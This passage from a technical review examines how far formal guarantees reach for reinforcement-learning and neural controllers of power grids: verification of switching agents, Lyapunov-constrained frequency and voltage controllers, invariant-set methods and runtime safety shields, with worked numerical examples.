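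An analysis can include these interactions without covering the whole system at once. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) analyses each agent together with the possible states of its neighbours. For a line of five vehicles, this gave the same bounds as analysing all five at once, but took 21 seconds instead of more than 11 hours. The method is fast because each vehicle depends directly only on the one in front. A transmission grid is harder to divide in this way because switching one line changes the flows on many others.

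**Errors in the grid model.** A closed-loop proof also depends on the numbers in the model. In the earlier example, suppose the growth factor of 1.2 could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3. Each step then multiplies the deviation by between 0.6 and 0.8, and the bound after ten steps rises from 0.028 to 0.107, which is still useful. But if the true factor were 1.6, the deviation would grow by 10 per cent a step, and the proof would not apply.

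Gates and colleagues included this kind of uncertainty by requiring their bounds to hold for every combination of the extreme values in the model. When they applied this to the vehicles with an error of 1 per cent, the sets of possible states grew. Engineers using this method on a grid would still have to justify the size of the error, which means knowing how far line parameters, generator responses and protection settings could differ from the model.

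### Attempts on grid controllers

Gates and colleagues also applied their method to a model of a four-area power system. Neural networks adjusted generation in each area to limit frequency deviations after a change in load. The networks learned by imitating model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans several steps ahead, rather than by trial and error.

The analysis enclosed every state that the four areas could reach in three one-second steps, so it covered the closed loop. But it used a linear model, small networks with two layers of ten units, a very small range of starting states and one known change in load. It also enclosed the states only at whole seconds. Extending the result to a real grid would require a proof that covers many possible load changes and a period much longer than three seconds.

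Maiti and Dey (2024) made a more ambitious attempt in *Smart Grid Security: A Verified Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework to Counter Cyber-Physical Attacks*. They trained an agent to defend a grid against attackers who switch hijacked appliances on and off, falsify sensor readings or take over circuit breakers. The agent observes frequencies, line flows, generator outputs and anomaly-detector readings, and responds by disconnecting loads or lines and by reducing or tripping generation.

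After training, Maiti and Dey passed a set of possible observations through the agent's network, layer by layer, splitting the set whenever a ReLU unit could be either on or off. They then checked whether the outputs overlapped with a set of unsafe frequencies. With a safe range of 59.5 to 60.5 Hz, they found counterexamples. With a wider range of 58 to 62 Hz, they found none, and concluded that the agent prevents damage to customers' equipment under all attack scenarios.

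The check can show that the network's outputs avoid a chosen set of numbers for every observation in the input set, but not that the grid stays between 58 and 62 Hz. The outputs are control actions, such as how much generation to trip. Working out the frequency that follows from an action takes a model of the grid, and the verification algorithm doesn't include one. The input set also allows frequencies of up to 80 Hz, at which the grid would already be far outside the safe range before the agent acted.

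The wider range is also a weak definition of safety. Maiti and Dey chose it because equipment damage begins outside it, but conventional protection intervenes earlier. According to their table of protection settings, generators trip after 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz. A grid could therefore lose its generators without leaving the range Maiti and Dey define as safe.

The evidence that the agent works comes from simulations of grids with 14, 37 and 39 buses. In one test on the 14-bus grid, attackers manipulated 30 per cent of the load. The agent kept the average frequency of the generators within 59.5 to 60.5 Hz by shedding 5 per cent of the load and tripping 10 per cent of generation, while conventional protection let the frequency fall below 58 Hz. On the 39-bus grid, the agent kept frequency deviations below 2 Hz when the line parameters were wrong by up to 10 per cent. Training included only one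 type of attack at a time, and Maiti and Dey acknowledge that the agent may do worse against several at once.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini considered formal verification impractical during training because it takes too much computation and someone has to write the safety rules by hand. They instead recorded the states in which an agent's actions made the grid unstable, and restarted some of its later training from those states. The share of these restarts fell to zero as training went on.

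The researchers tested this on a grid with six substations, where the agent controlled redispatch and cuts to renewable output. Over 50 training runs per method, agents with the extra practice earned higher rewards on average and pushed lines above 95 per cent of their limits less often. These averages do not guarantee that an agent will behave correctly in every state. The researchers have not yet produced the explanations that the paper's title refers to. They plan to show operators how a change in the observations would have changed the agent's action, which could help an operator spot a bad decision but would not prove that the other decisions are good.

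*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training method and tested it on tasks that included power networks. The researchers used formal verification to measure how closely agents keep to a preferred behaviour. This measurement can show that retraining has made violations less common, but only a result of zero violations would rule them out for the inputs checked.

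No larger verified grid policy appears to have been published in 2026. Enrico Marchesini, who led the work on *RL2Grid*, co-wrote both the 2026 survey and the 2026 study of recurrent policies, but neither includes a verification test on a grid. According to the survey, multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks in any field.

### Training policies that are easier to verify

Designers can choose policies that are simpler to analyse instead of looking for better verifiers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this for classifiers by setting most of the classifiers' weights to zero. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), Tian, Zhi and colleagues proposed a more thorough change for policies with continuous actions.

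Their method divides the state space into boxes. Within each box, the action is a linear function of the state. In one of their examples, which has two state variables and four boxes, the policy for the box where both variables are negative is approximately

a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂

A neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the coefficients for each box. After training, the researchers read out the coefficients and discard the network. The verifier can then put the linear functions directly into the system's equations, as in the substitution that turned 1.2x − 0.5x into 0.7x. It no longer has to approximate the policy, although it may still have to approximate a nonlinear system.

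The policies earned about as much reward as conventional neural networks and took slightly longer to train. Verification was up to 438 times as fast, taking 3.3 seconds instead of 24 minutes in the best case. The CartPole policy needed 16 boxes, and the team verified it in 151 seconds, while two existing tools failed on a conventional network for the same task.

The largest test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has 12 variables. The team verified 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the existing tools had completed only two steps when they reached their two-hour limit. A single box was enough for a good quadrotor policy, so the verified controller was probably just one linear function for each of its three actions. That would make it as simple as a conventional linear controller, although reinforcement learning found its coefficients.

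Tian and colleagues did not test their method on a grid. It would suit redispatch or voltage control better than switching, because its actions are continuous. It could also need too many boxes. Dividing the output range of each of the 62 generators on the 118-bus grid into two would give 2^62, or about 5 × 10^18, boxes. A designer could divide only a few important quantities, such as the loading of the lines most likely to overload, but the policy might then perform worse. Even with a linear policy, a verifier would have to handle the grid's nonlinear equations, and a different set of them after every line outage.

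## Frequency and voltage controllers built to be stable

With the verification methods described so far, designers train a network and then try to prove that it has a property. They can instead restrict the network before training so that every network training could produce has a property proved in advance. Researchers have done this for controllers that steady frequency and voltage, which shows that some learned grid controllers can come with guarantees.

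The clearest case is the frequency controller in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, by Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020). It runs on inverters, the devices that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Primary frequency control is the automatic response that acts within seconds to stop a sudden fall in frequency. Conventional generators respond roughly in proportion to the frequency deviation, a rule called droop. An inverter can follow almost any response curve, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to look for a better one. Each controller measures only the frequency at its own bus.

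### Why the curve has to slope upwards

A grid with a single machine is enough to show what can go wrong. Let ω be the deviation of frequency from its nominal value, and u(ω) the amount by which the inverter cuts its power output in response. In suitable units,

dω/dt = −ω − u(ω)

The term −ω is natural damping, which pulls the frequency back toward its normal value. Suppose training produces a curve u with slope −3 at the origin. For small deviations, dω/dt = −ω + 3ω = 2ω, so deviations grow as e^(2t). A deviation of 0.001 Hz would reach 0.4 Hz after three seconds if the slope stayed the same.

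Now suppose that u increases with ω and passes through the origin. It then has the same sign as ω, so the inverter cuts power when frequency is high and adds power when it is low. Let V = ½ω². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = ω · dω/dt = −ω² − ω·u(ω) ≤ −2V

because ω·u(ω) is never negative. The deviation therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), whatever the exact curve. V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system returns to equilibrium. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, since a slope of −0.5 would also be stable here, but it is easy to enforce.

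On a grid with many buses, the machines also pull on one another through the lines. The swing equations describe this:

dθ_i/dt = ω_i
M_i · dω_i/dt = p_i − D_i·ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j)

Here θ_i is the phase angle at bus i, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of a common reference. M_i is inertia, D_i is damping, p_i is generation minus load, and B_ij is the strength of the line between buses i and j. The last term is the power flowing out of bus i, which depends on the angle differences.

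If generation and load balance and every u_i(0) is 0, the grid has an equilibrium at nominal frequency, with angles θ*. The main part of the Lyapunov function used by Cui and colleagues can then be written as

V = ½ Σ_i M_i·ω_i² + W

W = Σ_lines B_ij·[cos(θ*_i − θ*_j) − cos(θ_i − θ_j)] − Σ_i p_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)

The first part of V resembles the kinetic energy of the spinning machines. W resembles the energy stored in springs between them, with the lines as springs. To find how V changes, differentiate each part and substitute the swing equations:

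- The kinetic part changes at the rate Σ_i ω_i·[p_i − D_i·ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j)].
- W changes at the rate Σ_i ω_i·[Σ_j B_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j) − p_i].

When we add the two, the p_i and sine terms cancel, because energy that leaves the machines goes into the lines and comes back again. What remains is

dV/dt = −Σ_i D_i·ω_i² − Σ_i ω_i·u_i(ω_i)

Natural damping always removes energy. A controller whose curve increases through the origin never adds energy, so it acts as extra friction. A controller whose curve decreases near the origin adds energy there.

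V still stops falling briefly (dV/dt = 0) when every frequency is nominal but the angles are wrong. Cui and colleagues fix this by adding a small third term to V, which lets them prove that V shrinks exponentially. If the grid settles away from nominal frequency, as it can after a lasting change in load, the same argument works with deviations measured from the new equilibrium.

### A network that can only slope upwards

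The researchers still had to build a neural network that always produces such a curve. For positive deviations, they add up ReLU units that switch on one after another as ω rises:

u(ω) = q₁·max(0, ω) + q₂·max(0, ω − a₂) + q₃·max(0, ω − a₃) + …

with 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ and so on. The result is a chain of straight pieces, and the slope of each piece is the sum of the weights q switched on so far. Individual weights may be negative, but no such sum may be. The network enforces this by learning the slopes k₁, k₂, … themselves, restricting them to zero or above, and setting q₁ = k₁, q₂ = k₂ − k₁ and so on.

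For example, suppose the curve bends at 0.05 and 0.1 Hz and the learned slopes are 2, 0.5 and 4. The weights are then 2, −1.5 and 3.5. At a deviation of 0.12 Hz, the output is 2 × 0.12 − 1.5 × 0.07 + 3.5 × 0.02 = 0.205, and it keeps rising as the deviation grows. A mirror-image set of units handles negative deviations. The network clips its output to the inverter's power limits, which flattens the curve at both ends but never makes it fall.

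Every setting of the slopes and bends therefore satisfies the stability condition, including the random setting before training starts, so nobody has to verify the trained network. The restriction removes little flexibility, because Cui and colleagues prove that with enough units the network can approximate any smooth enough increasing curve through the origin. Droop is one such curve, a straight line, so the method widens a family of controllers that operators already use.

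The proof doesn't use the particular values of M_i, D_i or B_ij either. Unlike the certificates for optimal-power-flow networks, this one remains valid for the new topology after a line trips, provided that the remaining grid still has a suitable equilibrium and the disturbance has not pushed the grid too far from it.

### An unstable controller with a good training record

Cui and colleagues trained their controllers on the New England test grid, which has 39 buses and 10 generators. Training minimized a combination of the largest frequency deviation at each bus and the power the controllers used. For comparison, they trained ordinary neural networks with no restriction on the curve.

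The training loss of both kinds of controller leveled off, as it should when learning succeeds. In later simulations, however, the unrestricted controllers made frequencies and angles swing widely, while the restricted ones brought the grid back to equilibrium. The researchers explain that training can check only a finite number of trajectories. Each trajectory was also only two seconds long (200 steps of 0.01 seconds). An instability that multiplied deviations by 2.7 every two seconds would hardly have shown up in training, but after ten seconds it would have made them about 150 times as large.

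Averaged over different starting frequencies, the restricted controllers' cost was also about 11 per cent lower than that of the best droop controller. When one bus suddenly drew an extra 0.05 pu of power, they kept the largest frequency deviation about the same as droop did while using much less power. These tests used a more detailed generator model than the proof did, so they are evidence that the controllers tolerate some error in the swing equations, but they do not extend the proof to the detailed model.

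### The region the proof covers

The guarantee has no time limit, but it covers only some starting states. The energy argument holds only for states with too little energy to reach the boundary where the angles at the two ends of a line differ by 90 degrees. These states form a whole region, not just the immediate surroundings of the equilibrium, but the theorem states a wider one. According to the theorem, the grid returns to equilibrium from any state in which the angles at the two ends of every line differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever the frequencies. This is wrong because two generators with equal angles but very different speeds can slip past each other. The angle between two generators joined by one line moves like a pendulum, which can swing over the top even from hanging straight down if it is hit hard enough.

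The theorem also requires the grid to have an equilibrium to return to, so it does not apply if a storm disconnects more generation than the inverters can replace.

Two simplifications in the model matter more. The model holds voltages at 1 pu, so the proof does not cover a collapse driven by rising voltages, such as the Iberian one. It also assumes that lines have no resistance. The sine terms in the derivation cancel only because all the power that enters a line comes out at the other end, whereas real lines lose some of it as heat.

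Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, note that nobody knows a formula for a suitable energy function on a grid with losses. They instead trained a second neural network to act as the energy function, penalising it wherever its value failed to fall as the grid's state changed. By the end of training, the network met the required conditions at about 99.9 per cent of sampled states. They then used it to penalise the controller during the controller's training.

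In a test on the 39-bus grid, two lines were disconnected after six seconds. The controller trained with the penalty brought frequency back within two seconds, after a deviation of about 0.1 Hz. The controller trained without it diverged. The paper describes the two as differing only in the penalty, which suggests that the second controller also had an increasing curve. If so, an increasing curve, which guarantees stability in a grid without losses, was not enough in a grid with losses, at least from that starting state.

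The penalty does not prove that the conditions hold in every state. One sampled state in a thousand still broke them, and the states between the samples are unchecked. Cui and Zhang leave verifying the learned function over a whole region to future work, which would bring back the computational problems of verifying a network after training.

### Stable but outside the limits

A Lyapunov proof shows that the grid returns to equilibrium. Operators also need frequency to stay within limits during the return and the equilibrium itself to be acceptable.

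To see the difference, add an extra load d to the single machine:

dω/dt = −ω − u(ω) − d

If u(ω) = 2ω and d = 0.3, the frequency settles where 3ω = −0.3, at a deviation of −0.1. The controller is stable, but if the lower limit is −0.05, the frequency settles below it.

A slower layer of control normally removes this remaining deviation. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022) built a learned controller that removes it directly. The controller reacts to a running total of past deviations, adjusted so that neighbouring controllers share the cost. This total can stop changing only when frequency is back at its nominal value. They proved that any strictly increasing curve through the origin keeps this system stable too. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) uses the same kind of stacked-ReLU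 network for a similar task.

Restoring nominal frequency in the end does not prevent a deep dip first. Suppose that a generator tied to a large grid starts at nominal frequency, but with its angle δ 0.5 radians away from equilibrium, and that

dδ/dt = ω
dω/dt = −δ − 0.2ω

Total energy never rises, but the frequency deviation still grows from zero to about 0.43 radians per second (0.07 Hz) before it dies away, because energy stored in the angle turns into speed. Jiang and colleagues warn that a large frequency dip in the first few seconds can trigger protection equipment and even cause cascading failures. The swing equations don't model protection relays, so a controller could satisfy its stability theorem while the real grid blacked out.

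Control engineers treated stability and staying within frequency limits as separate requirements before they applied learning to frequency control. *Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2018) lists both as goals and calls the second "frequency invariance", meaning that a frequency that starts within its limits never leaves them. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived conditions under which a learned controller achieves both. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025) proved that a controller for several connected areas achieves invariance and also brings a frequency outside its limits back within a finite time, which was about three seconds in its simulations.

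Such proofs look at the boundary. For the single machine with a lower limit of −0.1, the frequency must not be falling when ω = −0.1. With an extra load of 0.3, this requires

0.1 − u(−0.1) − 0.3 ≥ 0

so the inverter has to supply at least 0.2 at that point. If its battery can supply only 0.15, no controller can hold the limit, and the frequency will settle at −0.15. An increasing controller would still be stable. A guarantee about limits therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and enough power to meet it, while a guarantee of stability can do without either, as long as an equilibrium exists.

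### Learning inside a region that a simple controller can hold

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, start from the limits instead. They describe the grid with a linear model,

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + E·d_t

in which x contains the angles and frequencies, u the inverters' actions, and d the disturbances, such as changes in load. The disturbances can take any values within a bounded set D. The researchers then compute a region S of states, inside the operating limits, with a special property: from every state in S, some permitted action keeps the next state in S, whatever disturbance in D occurs. This is a robust controlled-invariant set. They find a large one by searching for it together with a simple linear controller, u = Kx, that can hold the grid inside it.

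The linear controller is safe but not especially efficient, so learning takes over the choice of action within S. For each state x, there is a set of safe actions:

Ω(x) = all permitted u for which A·x + B·u + E·d is in S for every d in D

If a policy always picks its action from Ω(x), the state never leaves S. This follows by induction on time steps, so the proof doesn't require tracing trajectories through a neural network.

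One example is the deviation that grew by 20 per cent a step in the discussion of multi-step verification. With a disturbance d added, it follows x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t + u_t + d_t, where d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x has to stay between −1 and 1. The linear controller u = −0.4x makes the next deviation 0.8x + d, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9 for any x in the allowed range, so the whole range can serve as S.

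| Current deviation x | Linear controller's action | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 to −0.3 |

The neural network can produce a wide range of actions when x is near zero, but only a narrow range near the limit. It outputs a number v between −1 and 1, which a fixed formula scales to fit the range of safe actions around the linear controller's action. At x = 1, the action is −0.4 + 0.1v, which is safe for every v. With several inverters, v has several components, and a formula called a gauge map scales it to fit a many-sided region of safe actions. Because the network is trained with this map as part of the policy, the controller does not have to solve an optimisation problem while it is running.

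Larger disturbances shrink the region. If d can reach 0.4, S can extend only from −0.5 to 0.5. If d can exceed 0.5, no such region exists, because the disturbance can be larger than the controller's strongest action. Checking only one step ahead is not enough. With disturbances of up to 0.4, a deviation of 0.9 looks acceptable because the strongest action keeps the next one at or below 0.98. But from 0.98, the following deviation can reach 1.08 whatever the controller does. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems* (2021), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, gives this as the reason for using an invariant set.

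The test used a 9-bus grid with three generators, three controllable inverters and three varying loads, and required angle deviations to stay within 0.1 radians. The learned policy kept them within this limit throughout training and testing, at a lower cost than the linear controller. A second policy, trained with a penalty for breaking the limits, broke them early in training, respected them by the end of training, and broke them again in testing.

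The guarantee depends on how accurately A, B, E and D describe the real grid. Tabas and Zhang can allow for errors in the linear model by treating them as extra disturbances, but this requires a bound on those errors, and a more cautious bound leaves a smaller S. The policy also needs the angles and frequencies of the whole grid, while the controllers of Cui and colleagues need only local measurements. If a line trips, A changes and the old S may no longer be invariant. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in topology to future work.

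### Voltage control and the danger of reacting too strongly

Solar panels and electric cars can make voltage on local distribution networks rise and fall quickly. Inverters can correct these changes by adjusting their reactive power. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) applies the idea of an increasing curve to this task, but voltage control needs an additional condition.

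Their inverters adjust reactive power in steps. If v_t is the list of voltage deviations at step t, then

v_(t+1) = v_t − X·u(v_t)

where the matrix X describes how strongly reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every bus. With one bus, X = 1 and u(v) = kv, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. A slope of 0.5 halves it. A slope of 3 multiplies it by −2, so the voltage overshoots further each time, and a deviation of 0.01 pu becomes 0.32 pu after five steps. The slope has to stay between 0 and 2.

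With several buses, the researchers prove that the network is stable near its target voltage if the slope at each bus i stays between 0 and a limit k_i, where the limits together satisfy

diag(k₁, …, k_N) ≺ 2X⁻¹

This means that 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of limits has only positive eigenvalues. The simplest choice is the same limit at every bus, but this restricts buses that could safely react more strongly. In the paper's small example with two controlled buses, a common limit would be about 2.0. Choosing separate limits to let the learned controllers react as strongly as possible, with both buses weighted equally, gives about 7.3 at one bus and 1.5 at the other.

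On a 33-bus test network, neural networks trained without these limits made voltages oscillate widely. With the limits, the learned controllers were stable, and their control cost was about 18 per cent lower than that of the best linear controllers. The controller at each bus learned by trial and error from its own measurements, but setting the limits requires knowing X, which depends on the network's topology and line parameters. If reconfiguring the network increased X, this proof would require new limits, unlike the frequency proof. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) loosens the requirement for inverters that can exchange data, so that only their combined response has to be increasing.

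The frequency proof needs no upper limit on the slope because it assumes that each controller reacts instantly. Suppose that the single machine's controller has slope 10 but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dω/dt = −ω(t) − 10·ω(t − τ)

Oscillations stop dying out at a delay of τ ≈ 0.17. With a longer delay, the controller is unstable even though its curve increases and passes through the origin. An engineer installing such a controller would have to limit its slope to suit the equipment.

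### A microgrid controller trained by imitation

Frequency can change very quickly in a microgrid, a small grid that can supply itself, because it has few heavy spinning machines to resist a change. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a neural network that makes wind turbines release extra power when frequency drops. The network learns by imitating solutions from an optimisation program rather than by trial and error, which the team argues makes training more efficient.

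The stability proof uses a linear model of the microgrid with four variables: the diesel generator's speed, its mechanical power, its fuel valve and the turbine's rotor speed. It requires a Lyapunov function of the form V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix to be found. It accounts for the neural network by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines through the origin. The requirement that V fall at every step then becomes a matrix inequality that standard software can check. Training alternates between copying the expert's actions and restoring the inequality.

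The controller needed both stability and good behaviour in the first seconds. A simple linear controller that the team trained without a stability condition kept the initial frequency dip within the limit and then diverged.

The certificate covers the stability of the reduced model, but not the frequency limit. The inequality leaves out the load change, so it does not bound how far frequency falls. The network learns the limit only by copying an expert that stays within it. Since the expert uses as little wind power as possible, frequency drops almost exactly to the limit, and small copying errors push some trajectories slightly below it. Kamal and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit in training to leave a margin, and note that brief violations usually do not trip protection relays.

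Their detailed simulations used a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators, three wind turbines and a lower frequency limit of 59.5 Hz. After a sudden power shortfall of 0.75 MW, frequency dropped to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and to about 59.5 Hz with it. Two such controllers operating together also kept frequency within the limit without communicating. This is good evidence for the disturbances tested, but the proof does not establish everything that "performance-guaranteed" in the title implies.

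### What the proofs include

The studies differ in which parts of a real grid their mathematics represents.

| Study | Line losses | Delays | Power limits of inverters | Inverter behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (frequency) | Left out | Left out of the proof; simulations include the inverters' frequency measurement | Included | Instant in the proof |
| Jiang and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Not covered, since a clipped curve is not strictly increasing | Instant |
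| Cui and Zhang | Included, but with no proof | Left out | Enforced, but with no proof | Instant |
| Tabas and Zhang | Left out, unless added as a disturbance | Left out | Included | Instant |
| Cui and colleagues (voltage) | Left out | Fixed steps only | Enforced by clipping; proof covers only small deviations | Instant at each step |
| Kamal and colleagues | No network in the proof | Engine and governor lags included | In the expert's problem, not in the proof | Simplified turbine model in the proof; detailed in simulations |

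Kamal and colleagues also add a deadband, which sets very small control signals to zero so that prediction errors do not waste wind energy. The deadband is probably harmless, but their stability condition applies to the network without it, so the certified controller is not quite the same as the simulated one.

These omissions make the guarantees conditional, but the guarantees are still useful. An engineer can measure a delay or estimate the losses on a line, then check whether the proof leaves enough margin for them. This is much less work than searching every operating state for a hidden failure.

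### Why the method does not carry over to switching lines

When frequency is too high, reducing power is always the right direction for a frequency controller. In the proof, this becomes the condition ω_i·u_i(ω_i) ≥ 0, which anyone can check at each bus without looking at the rest of the grid. Switching controllers have no equivalent condition because no arrangement of busbars counts as "more" than another, so it makes no sense to ask whether a switching policy is increasing. The effect of a switch also depends on flows elsewhere in the grid, and the dispatchers at Landesbergen raised the current they had meant to lower.

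Switching also changes the energy function. Power adjustments add damping and leave the function unchanged, but opening a line removes that line's term from it. Suppose two identical lines, each with B = 1, carry a total of 1.2 between two buses. The angle difference satisfies 2·sin θ = 1.2, which gives about 37 degrees. If a policy opens one line, the other would need sin θ = 1.2, which is impossible. Unless generators or inverters quickly reduce the transfer by at least a sixth, the grid has no equilibrium and the stability theorem no longer applies.

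Even where an equilibrium exists, it may overload a line. The swing equations contain no thermal limits, so a grid can be stable with a line loaded to 1.2 times its thermal limit until protection disconnects the line. Switching agents exist mainly to prevent such overloads.

Invariant sets come closer to what a switching policy needs because they deal with limits directly. But the gauge map works by scaling actions within a continuous safe range, and a switch can only be open or closed. A designer would also need a region that remains safe across every topology the policy might create, each with its own matrix A. For a single decision, it is far easier to calculate the flows that would result from the policy's proposed action.

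## Simulating each action before it is carried out

A separate program, called a shield, can run this calculation whenever the policy proposes an action, and block the action if the predicted flows are unsafe. With a shield, nobody has to trust the policy. Verifying a neural network means covering every input in a large set, but a shield checks only one action in one state, so the size of the neural network doesn't matter. At Landesbergen in 2006, a single accurate load-flow calculation would have shown the dispatchers that coupling the busbars would raise the current.

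*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. The shield can sit in front of the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the agent and replace an action only if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield should interfere as little as possible so that the agent can still pursue its reward.

### A shield for switching lines

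Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a shield behind policies trained with PPO on the 14-bus grid. Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
3. If the predicted loading of any line is above 1, the shield rejects the action.
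4. The shield then searches a short, prepared list of alternatives and carries out the admissible one that differs from the proposal in the fewest control changes.

The paper's appendix describes a simpler version with a limit of 0.98. The only actions are doing nothing and disconnecting a single line, and the shield replaces every rejected action with doing nothing. The appendix mentions no check on whether doing nothing is safe.

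Malik capped each run at 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the outage tests, a line was out from the start of each run. These tests also included a two-level controller, in which the policy chooses among predefined topology goals and a lower layer carries them out.

| Test on the 14-bus grid | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary runs | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 |
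| | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 |
| 20 runs with an outage | Policy alone | 50.4 | 1.21 |
| | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 |

Under outages, the shield made the ordinary policy last about three times as long. The two-level policy completed all 20 runs, but by the formula for clean test records, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of such runs. The shield probably contributed little to this result, since it rejected an average of only one action every four runs, compared with about 24 per run for the ordinary policy. Malik reports no outage test of the two-level policy without a shield, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

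Malik also tested the two-level controller on other grids without retraining it. On one unfamiliar grid, it lasted an average of 190.2 steps over 20 runs. On a larger grid with 59 lines, both it and the ordinary policy without a shield lasted all 200 steps, with almost the same peak loadings (0.87 and 0.88). The large-grid test was therefore too easy to show whether a shield helps there. It also probably used only five runs, the paper's default for each result.

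### Why runs end early behind a shield

With the shield in place, random actions kept the grid running for only 102 steps, fewer than the trained policy managed without the shield. If the shield enforced safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution", as Malik says, random actions would have been as safe as the trained policy's actions.

Some early endings probably come from events that the shield's simulation leaves out, such as a lightning strike a minute after the proposed action. An outage can overload a line before the policy can respond, and the shield checks only the policy's actions. This may be why the average peak loading under outages was 1.14 with the shield in place, although the shield rejects any action that it predicts will take a line above 1.

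Rejecting an action also doesn't make the alternative safe. If a line is about to overload, doing nothing may be as bad as the action the shield blocked, or worse.

A series of individually acceptable actions can also weaken the grid gradually. If the only actions are doing nothing and disconnecting a line, a random policy will keep disconnecting lines. Each disconnection may leave every line's loading below its limit but reduce the spare capacity for the next disturbance. Malik does not break down these endings by cause, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

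The same thing happens with a stronger agent on the 118-bus grid. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* ranks its possible actions with a neural network and simulates them in order until one brings every line below 90 per cent of its limit. If none does, it takes no action. Across 52 week-long scenarios, each repeated with 20 random seeds, its median survival was 1,293 of 2,016 steps, or about four and a half days. The agent learned by imitation rather than trial and error, but this does not affect the simulated check.

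### Safe now, overloaded later

A one-step check can fail even without an unexpected outage. Suppose a line with a 100 MW limit carries 95 MW, and rising demand will add 5 MW in each of the next two steps. A generator can reduce the flow by up to 3 MW in each step, and the reductions add up.

| Choice | Flow after one step | Flow after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then reduce by 3 MW | 100 MW | 102 MW |
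| Reduce by 3 MW, then by another 3 MW | 97 MW | 99 MW |

Waiting passes the first check because 100 MW does not exceed the limit. By the second step, no available action can prevent an overload, although acting at once would have avoided it.

A safety margin can help, but it can also cause an overload. With the limit of 0.98 in Malik's appendix, the shield would reject waiting, and the policy could reduce the flow to 97 MW. But at the second step, another reduction would give 99 MW, also above that limit. The shield would reject it and fall back on doing nothing, and the flow would rise to 102 MW, an overload that the rejected action would have prevented.

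Working backwards from the last increase shows which states are safe. With no increases left, any flow up to 100 MW is acceptable. With one left, the flow can be at most 98 MW, because it will rise by 5 MW and the generator can remove only 3 MW. With two left, it can be at most 96 MW. The starting flow of 95 MW is therefore safe, but waiting raises it to 100 MW with one increase left, which is 2 MW too high.

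Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields by treating control as a game in which the environment makes a move, such as increasing the flow, and the controller responds. The shield allows an action only if the controller can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The states from which the controller can always avoid unsafe ones serve the same purpose as the invariant sets used for frequency control.

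To solve this game, they need a simplified model that has a finite number of states and allows for everything the real system might do. Building such a model for a transmission grid would be difficult because the lines alone can fail in so many combinations. Marzari and colleagues note that shields of this kind have so far worked mainly in small tasks with discrete states.

### The cost of looking further ahead

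A simpler remedy is to simulate several steps instead of one. In the example above, simulating two steps is enough to reject the action of waiting. But if the policy can choose among k actions at each step, there are k^h sequences of h actions. The table is calculated for 50 possible actions, assuming each sequence takes a thousandth of a second to simulate.

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time to simulate them all |
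|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 1.7 hours |

The shield can stop as soon as it finds one safe continuation, so it will often need less time than a full search, but it must finish the search to prove that none exists. With a new decision due every five minutes, it could search three steps ahead, but not four. Even a two-step search would take about eight minutes on one computer if the shield also checked each sequence against the loss of any one of the 118-bus grid's 186 lines.

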